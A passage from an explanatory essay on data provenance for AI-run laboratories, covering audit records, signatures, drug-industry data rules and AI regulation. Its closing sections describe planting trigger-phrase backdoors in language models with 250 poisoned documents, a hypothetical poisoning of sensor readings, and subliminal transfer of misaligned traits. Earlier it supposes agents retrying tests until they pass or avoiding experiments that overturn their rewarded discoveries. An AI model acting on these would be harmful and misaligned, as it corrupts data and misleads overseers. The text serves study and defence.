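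The learned correction works only while the fault stays the same. If the sensor drifts until it reads 3 °C too warm, forecasts that rely on it will be about 1 °C too warm until someone retrains the model or adds a way for it to adjust. Over remote oceans, where balloons are rare, the correction also works only if the fault is the same as it is over land. Developers could miss both problems if they scored the forecasts against the same satellite, so they need to score them against balloons and stations as well.

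Weather is an unusually good subject for a system that learns from its mistakes. The outcome of each forecast is known within days, stations that the model didn't choose record much of that outcome, and many people notice when it rains on a day forecast to be dry. A laboratory making a compound that nobody else is trying to make has none of these advantages.

### When reality did correct the error

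The A-Lab's failures were a better check than its successes. Every attempt to make one target, a compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen, produced a different compound of the same elements. According to the calculations, this second compound should have been highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the calculations were probably wrong. The experiment could correct the database because the database contained a prediction that the result could contradict.

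The laboratory's successes rarely faced a test like that. A test for the compound of magnesium and nickel would have been easy to set and would have taken almost no extra laboratory time. Before the sample went into the X-ray machine, the software could have recorded that a missing peak near 21 degrees would count against the predicted structure, and listed the known compounds to rule out.

A second instrument can reveal a mistake only if it is sensitive to that mistake. Chemists often measure which elements a sample contains, and doing so would have helped to identify some of the A-Lab's mixtures. But this measurement can't distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one with the same composition. For the lead, tin and antimony compound, the laboratory would have needed a technique that can tell tin from antimony at each position in the crystal.

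Someone also needs a reason to look for the mistake. Willis had one because the cooling contradicted earlier findings, including his own. The US Navy and oceanographers had used such probes since the 1960s, but the probes' warm bias got less attention, perhaps partly because slightly warm readings seem unremarkable in a warming ocean. People tend to look harder for faults in results they don't expect, so a bias that agrees with expectations can last a long time. Palgrave and Schoop had the expertise to doubt the A-Lab's results and no stake in its success. The correction still took more than two years, although the laboratory had produced its 41 compounds in 17 days.

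Software could do some of this looking. Dara already lists rival explanations, and a laboratory could reserve some experiments for trying to overturn its own best results. But an agent that earns a reward for each discovery loses reward whenever such an experiment overturns one, so it would make sense to give the job to a separate system or to people who gain nothing from the discovery.

All of these corrections also concerned facts that some instrument could measure. If alloys come out just as strong when technicians work through the night, the alloy laboratory's model might conclude that the technicians don't mind the hours. More tests of the alloys would never contradict that conclusion, so someone would have to ask the technicians.

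## Whether people can audit data that no person has read

Every Argo reading records which float took it, so Josh Willis could trace much of the ocean's false cooling by comparing floats, without reading millions of temperatures one at a time.

Web text is easier to read than instrument data but harder to trace. A reader can tell whether a forum post about silver films is an advertisement or a joke, but may never find out which other sites copied it. Even basic facts about text collections can be missing. When Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative in 2023, they found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had licence error rates above 50%.

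Nobody can tell whether a number such as 0.044 is right just by looking at it. An auditor has to check how it was produced, compare it with other numbers, or repeat the measurement.

### One number from detector to training set

In the Chicago laboratory's data, 0.044 is the share of light that one silver film reflected. The table lists what an auditor would need to check that number. The temperature, time and wavelength are real, and the other details are invented.

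| What to record | Silver-film example | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Detector 2, 689-nanometre laser | One detector reads low |
| Calibration | Date of the last check, reading from the calibration layer | The detector has drifted since the check |
| Settings | 872.5 °C requested, 872.3 °C measured, 32 seconds | The heater missed its target |
| Sample | Glass in slot 41 | Someone swapped two films |
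| Software version | Analysis program 2.3 | An update changed the formula |
| Who or what chose the measurement | Acquisition rule 1.4, set by a named researcher | The rule avoided part of the range |

The last row is easy to forget. Farquhar and colleagues' correction for biased selection needs the probability that the system would pick each measurement, and nobody can calculate that later without knowing which selection rule the system was using and what data it had at the time.

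Suppose the detectors recorded 0.88 units of reflected light and 19.12 units of transmitted light. The software computes

0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 19.12) = 0.044

Before training, developers often rescale their data so that it averages zero. If the films have an average reflectivity of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the number becomes

(0.044 − 0.35) ÷ 0.2 = −1.53

The model trains on −1.53. An auditor who has only that number cannot check it, but one with the full record can work back to the readings of 0.88 and 19.12. If staff later discover that the transmission detector was reading 10% too low, they can correct 19.12 to about 21.24, which gives a reflectivity of 0.040. Software can then correct every affected entry without anyone repeating an experiment.

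This works only for conditions that somebody thought to record, and the Chicago laboratory's log missed some that affected its films.

### Linking the records

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a standard vocabulary for such histories in 2013, called PROV. It divides the world into entities (a film, a file, a number), activities (growing the film, analysing the file) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Standard relations connect them. The silver-film record might include these:

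- the value −1.53 *was derived from* the value 0.044
- the value 0.044 *was derived from* detector file 41
- film 41 *was generated by* deposition run 41
- run 41 *was associated with* acquisition rule 1.4
- acquisition rule 1.4 *acted on behalf of* the researcher who set it

With links like these, software can list every training entry that depends on detector 2, which staff will need if they find that detector 2 is faulty. Staff can use the fifth link to find the person responsible for the choice of experiment, even when an AI made that choice.

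PROV is a format, so it proves nothing by itself. Anyone can write a false history in it.

### Signatures, logs and leftovers

A digital signature makes a reading's history harder to falsify. The instrument stores a secret number, its private key, in a protected chip. The instrument computes a short fingerprint of the reading and its record, then signs the fingerprint with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes the reading from 0.044 to 0.144, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails.

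A valid signature shows that a device with the signing key produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reading is correct. A strength gauge that reads 20 megapascals too high will still produce validly signed records, and so will a hardness tester if an agent leaves a calibration block under its tip.

In 2025 Nikon added software to its Z6III camera to sign photographs, so that viewers could check where a picture came from. A photographer then used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates.

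Where the signing happens also matters. If the detector signs 0.88 and 19.12, an auditor can repeat the division. If a laboratory computer signs only the final 0.044, the auditor has to trust all the software in between, and an agent that writes code might be able to change that software.

An append-only log protects the whole collection. Each entry's fingerprint includes the one before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

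A hash function computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing entry 500 in a log of 10,000 changes every fingerprint from 500 onwards. The laboratory could hide the change by recomputing them all in seconds, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with someone outside. If an auditor recomputes the fingerprints and gets the deposited one, nobody has edited or deleted the entries it covers since the deposit.

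A log can be flawless and still omit results, as when a laboratory tests an alloy ten times and logs only the best one. If the testing instrument gives each reading a signed serial number, an auditor who finds only number 10 in the log can ask for the other nine.

Keeping raw files and samples is probably the most valuable of these measures. A sceptical chemist who has the raw X-ray pattern can try a different interpretation, whereas the A-Lab's critics had to reconstruct patterns from published graphs. If the sample has been kept too, the chemist can measure it again with a different instrument. Of the checks described here, only a new measurement can directly reveal that a reading is wrong when its signature is valid and its history is complete.

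Storage costs money, though, and samples change (silver tarnishes). Weather balloons and telescopes leave no sample. Nobody can measure last Tuesday's wind again, so an auditor can only check those readings against whatever other instruments recorded at the time.

### How drug makers do it

A regulator can't tell from a box of tablets whether the factory tested them properly, and inspectors can't read every test record. The drug industry has therefore spent decades on rules for trusting data that nobody outside the factory has read. Inspectors summarise these rules as ALCOA, which means that data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

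A self-driving laboratory can meet several of these requirements more easily than a person with a notebook, because its software records each reading immediately, along with which machine took it. Legibility is less clear-cut, since an inspector may be able to open a file of ten million voltages and still understand none of it.

In the United States, the regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has governed the industry's electronic records since 1997. It requires a time-stamped audit trail whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record, and the old value must remain visible. This makes it much harder to repeat a test until it passes and then delete the failures, a practice inspectors call testing into compliance. A laboratory agent with unlimited retries could do the same without any intent to deceive. Bioprocess Online (2025) reported in August that a revision of the regulation was under way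 but that the US Food and Drug Administration had not yet issued it.

The European equivalent is Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. The 2011 version has five pages, and the draft the European Commission released for comment in July 2025 has 19. According to GMP Publishing, the European Medicines Agency planned to finish the revision in the last quarter of 2026.

The Commission published a new Annex 22, on AI, alongside it. The annex drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft in early November 2026, with the final text due by the end of the year. The draft allows AI in critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, only if the model is fixed and always gives the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning, and generative AI such as language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP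 is good manufacturing practice). This may change, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing the exclusion after companies argued for generative AI, and that it scheduled a workshop on the annex for summer 2026.

The draft also treats human review as something a company has to test. If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it has to monitor that person's consistency and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output, but reviewers' time is limited.

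People can also miss a problem even when they check every output. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate how serious each factory incident was, and its quality team approved every rating. Months later, a review of the ratings by site showed that one site had never had an incident rated high-risk. The tool had learned from a factory that makes sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the incident low or medium.

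Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it. The error appeared only when people grouped the ratings by site, which they could do because every rating included its site's name. The same method exposed the faulty floats. It suits instrument data well because an auditor can compare a million readings by instrument, date or software version without understanding any single one.

These rules cover drug manufacture, so a laboratory searching for new alloys doesn't have to follow them, although it could adopt most of them. The ban on models that keep learning would be the hardest to adopt, because many such laboratories are designed to learn from each result.

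### What AI law asks for

AI law requires much less than drug law does. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers "all sources and types of data" from every stage of training. The form doesn't mention laboratory sensors, but it gives data from the Internet of Things (connected devices) as an example of machine-generated content. It also has an "Other" box next to text, images, audio and video, and a final section for sources that fit nowhere else. It therefore covers sensor data used to train any model subject to the requirement.

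The summary requires little detail. A company that trained a model on its own laboratory's measurements would describe them in a few sentences and give an approximate size. The size estimate may exclude datasets that keep growing, but the company has to say whether the model continues to train on new data. The EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it doesn't check individual items. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The summary exists mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and nobody could use it to find a faulty detector.

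The form covers instrument readings only if a model was trained on them, not if it just received them as input. OpenAI wouldn't have to list the yields that GPT-5 received during its protein experiments unless it trained on them. Periodic did train Neon on its laboratory's data, so it would have to list that data if Neon came within the rules. If Periodic counted as the provider of a modified model, it would list only the data it had added and name Kimi as the starting point.

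The EU's rules for general-purpose models usually don't cover a model trained only on measurements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A weather model trained with ten times that much computation, for example, is outside the rules. A company may therefore have to describe the instrument data used to train a chatbot, but not the data used to train a model on instrument data alone. A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well. The superlearner that Ineffable Intelligence plans might qualify this way, if it works.

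Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models that are built and used only for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The first exemption depends on why a system was made, so a university's purpose-built robot scientist would probably qualify, but a commercial language model doesn't become exempt because a chemist uses it. This is a sensible way to protect research, but it leaves many systems that gather their own data outside any requirement in the Act to record where the data came from.

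The Act has stricter data rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including rules about the origin of training data. Mondaq reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027. Few self-driving laboratories are likely to fall into those categories.

The United States has instead tried to produce more scientific data for AI. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (24 November 2025) told the Department of Energy to build a platform that trains scientific models on federal datasets and supports AI-directed experiments. The department had 120 days to identify the first data and models to use, "including digitization, standardization, metadata, and provenance tracking". It had 240 days to review the robotic laboratories at its research sites and the technical standards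 they need.

The order doesn't define provenance or say what a record should contain. It is more specific about security, with strict access rules and vetting for outside collaborators. Those measures can keep an intruder from changing a reading, but they don't address inaccurate readings from a faulty detector. The order also requires an annual report on the mission's progress but doesn't list data quality among the required topics. LawAI points out that an executive order can't provide new funding or legal authority by itself.

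The Genesis Mission has grown quickly, with 297 projects in its first-year cohort by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Its leader, Darío Gil, envisions an "Internet of Science", Zhang reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). If laboratories are to train models on one another's readings, they will have to share the calibration records too. The mission's platform will also hold synthetic data from the department's computers, so users will need labels that distinguish instrument measurements from model-generated data.

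### A few hundred bad records

Such labels are worth keeping partly because a very small amount of bad data can change a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published a test of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in training data.

The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and a string of random fragments. They wanted the model to work normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

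A hundred poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. Its 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

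A person who read one of those documents would probably notice the gibberish, but they would have to find one first. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the collection would hold about 260 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with instrument data. Liang and Liu's swapped protein measurements come closest, but they misled a search without planting a hidden trigger. A poisoned reading could be harder to spot than a poisoned document because it might look like an ordinary number. For example, an attacker could add 250 false records of a mixture staying cool at one unusual combination of settings where it actually overheats. An instrument that takes 200 readings a day would produce that many in less than two days. It isn't clear that 250 would be enough, since producing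 gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn and a model of reactor temperatures works differently from a chatbot.

Provenance wouldn't prevent this attack if the intruder changed the readings before the instrument signed them, but it would limit the damage. Staff who learned that someone had tampered with the instrument on two days in March could remove those days' records and retrain from an earlier copy of the model. Without the dates, they would have to distrust the whole dataset.

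### Traits that pass through numbers

With enough patience, a reader could find what somebody has planted in a poisoned dataset. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes a stranger effect, in which the data may contain nothing a reader could detect.

Researchers told a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. The researchers then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

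In another experiment, a model with emergent misalignment from training on insecure code passed on harmful traits through the numbers it wrote. Although the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, a model trained on the rest gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from well-behaved sources.

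The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points, and the mathematics helps explain why. Call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Let *d* be the small change in parameters that turned their shared starting model into the teacher, and let *Jd* be the effect of that change on the teacher's output. When the student takes one small step towards imitating the output, its own parameters change by *m*, and to a close approximation

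*d* · *m* = *η* × |*Jd*|²

where *η* is the step size. The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst neither towards it nor away. If the student starts from different parameters, the argument fails. It covers only a single small step, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect survives real training.

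A thermometer shares no parameters with a language model, so this argument gives no reason to think that raw readings carry a model's traits. But a laboratory's log also contains numbers that a model chose. GPT-5 set the ingredient amounts for most of the recipes in the Ginkgo project, and a log of those amounts looks a lot like the number lists in the experiment. A later model that started from the same parameters as GPT-5 and learned to imitate such recipes might also pick up some of GPT-5's traits.

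Nobody seems to have tested this either. Researchers could ask two versions of a model, one misaligned, to choose settings for the same harmless experiments. They could then train fresh copies of the model on the settings alone, the readings alone, or both. If only the copies trained on the misaligned model's settings changed, laboratories would need to know exactly which model chose the settings for each experiment. Developers who fill in the EU template are supposed to name the models that generated their synthetic data. But if a model picked the settings and a machine took the readings, they could list the log under "other sources", where they don't have to name the model.
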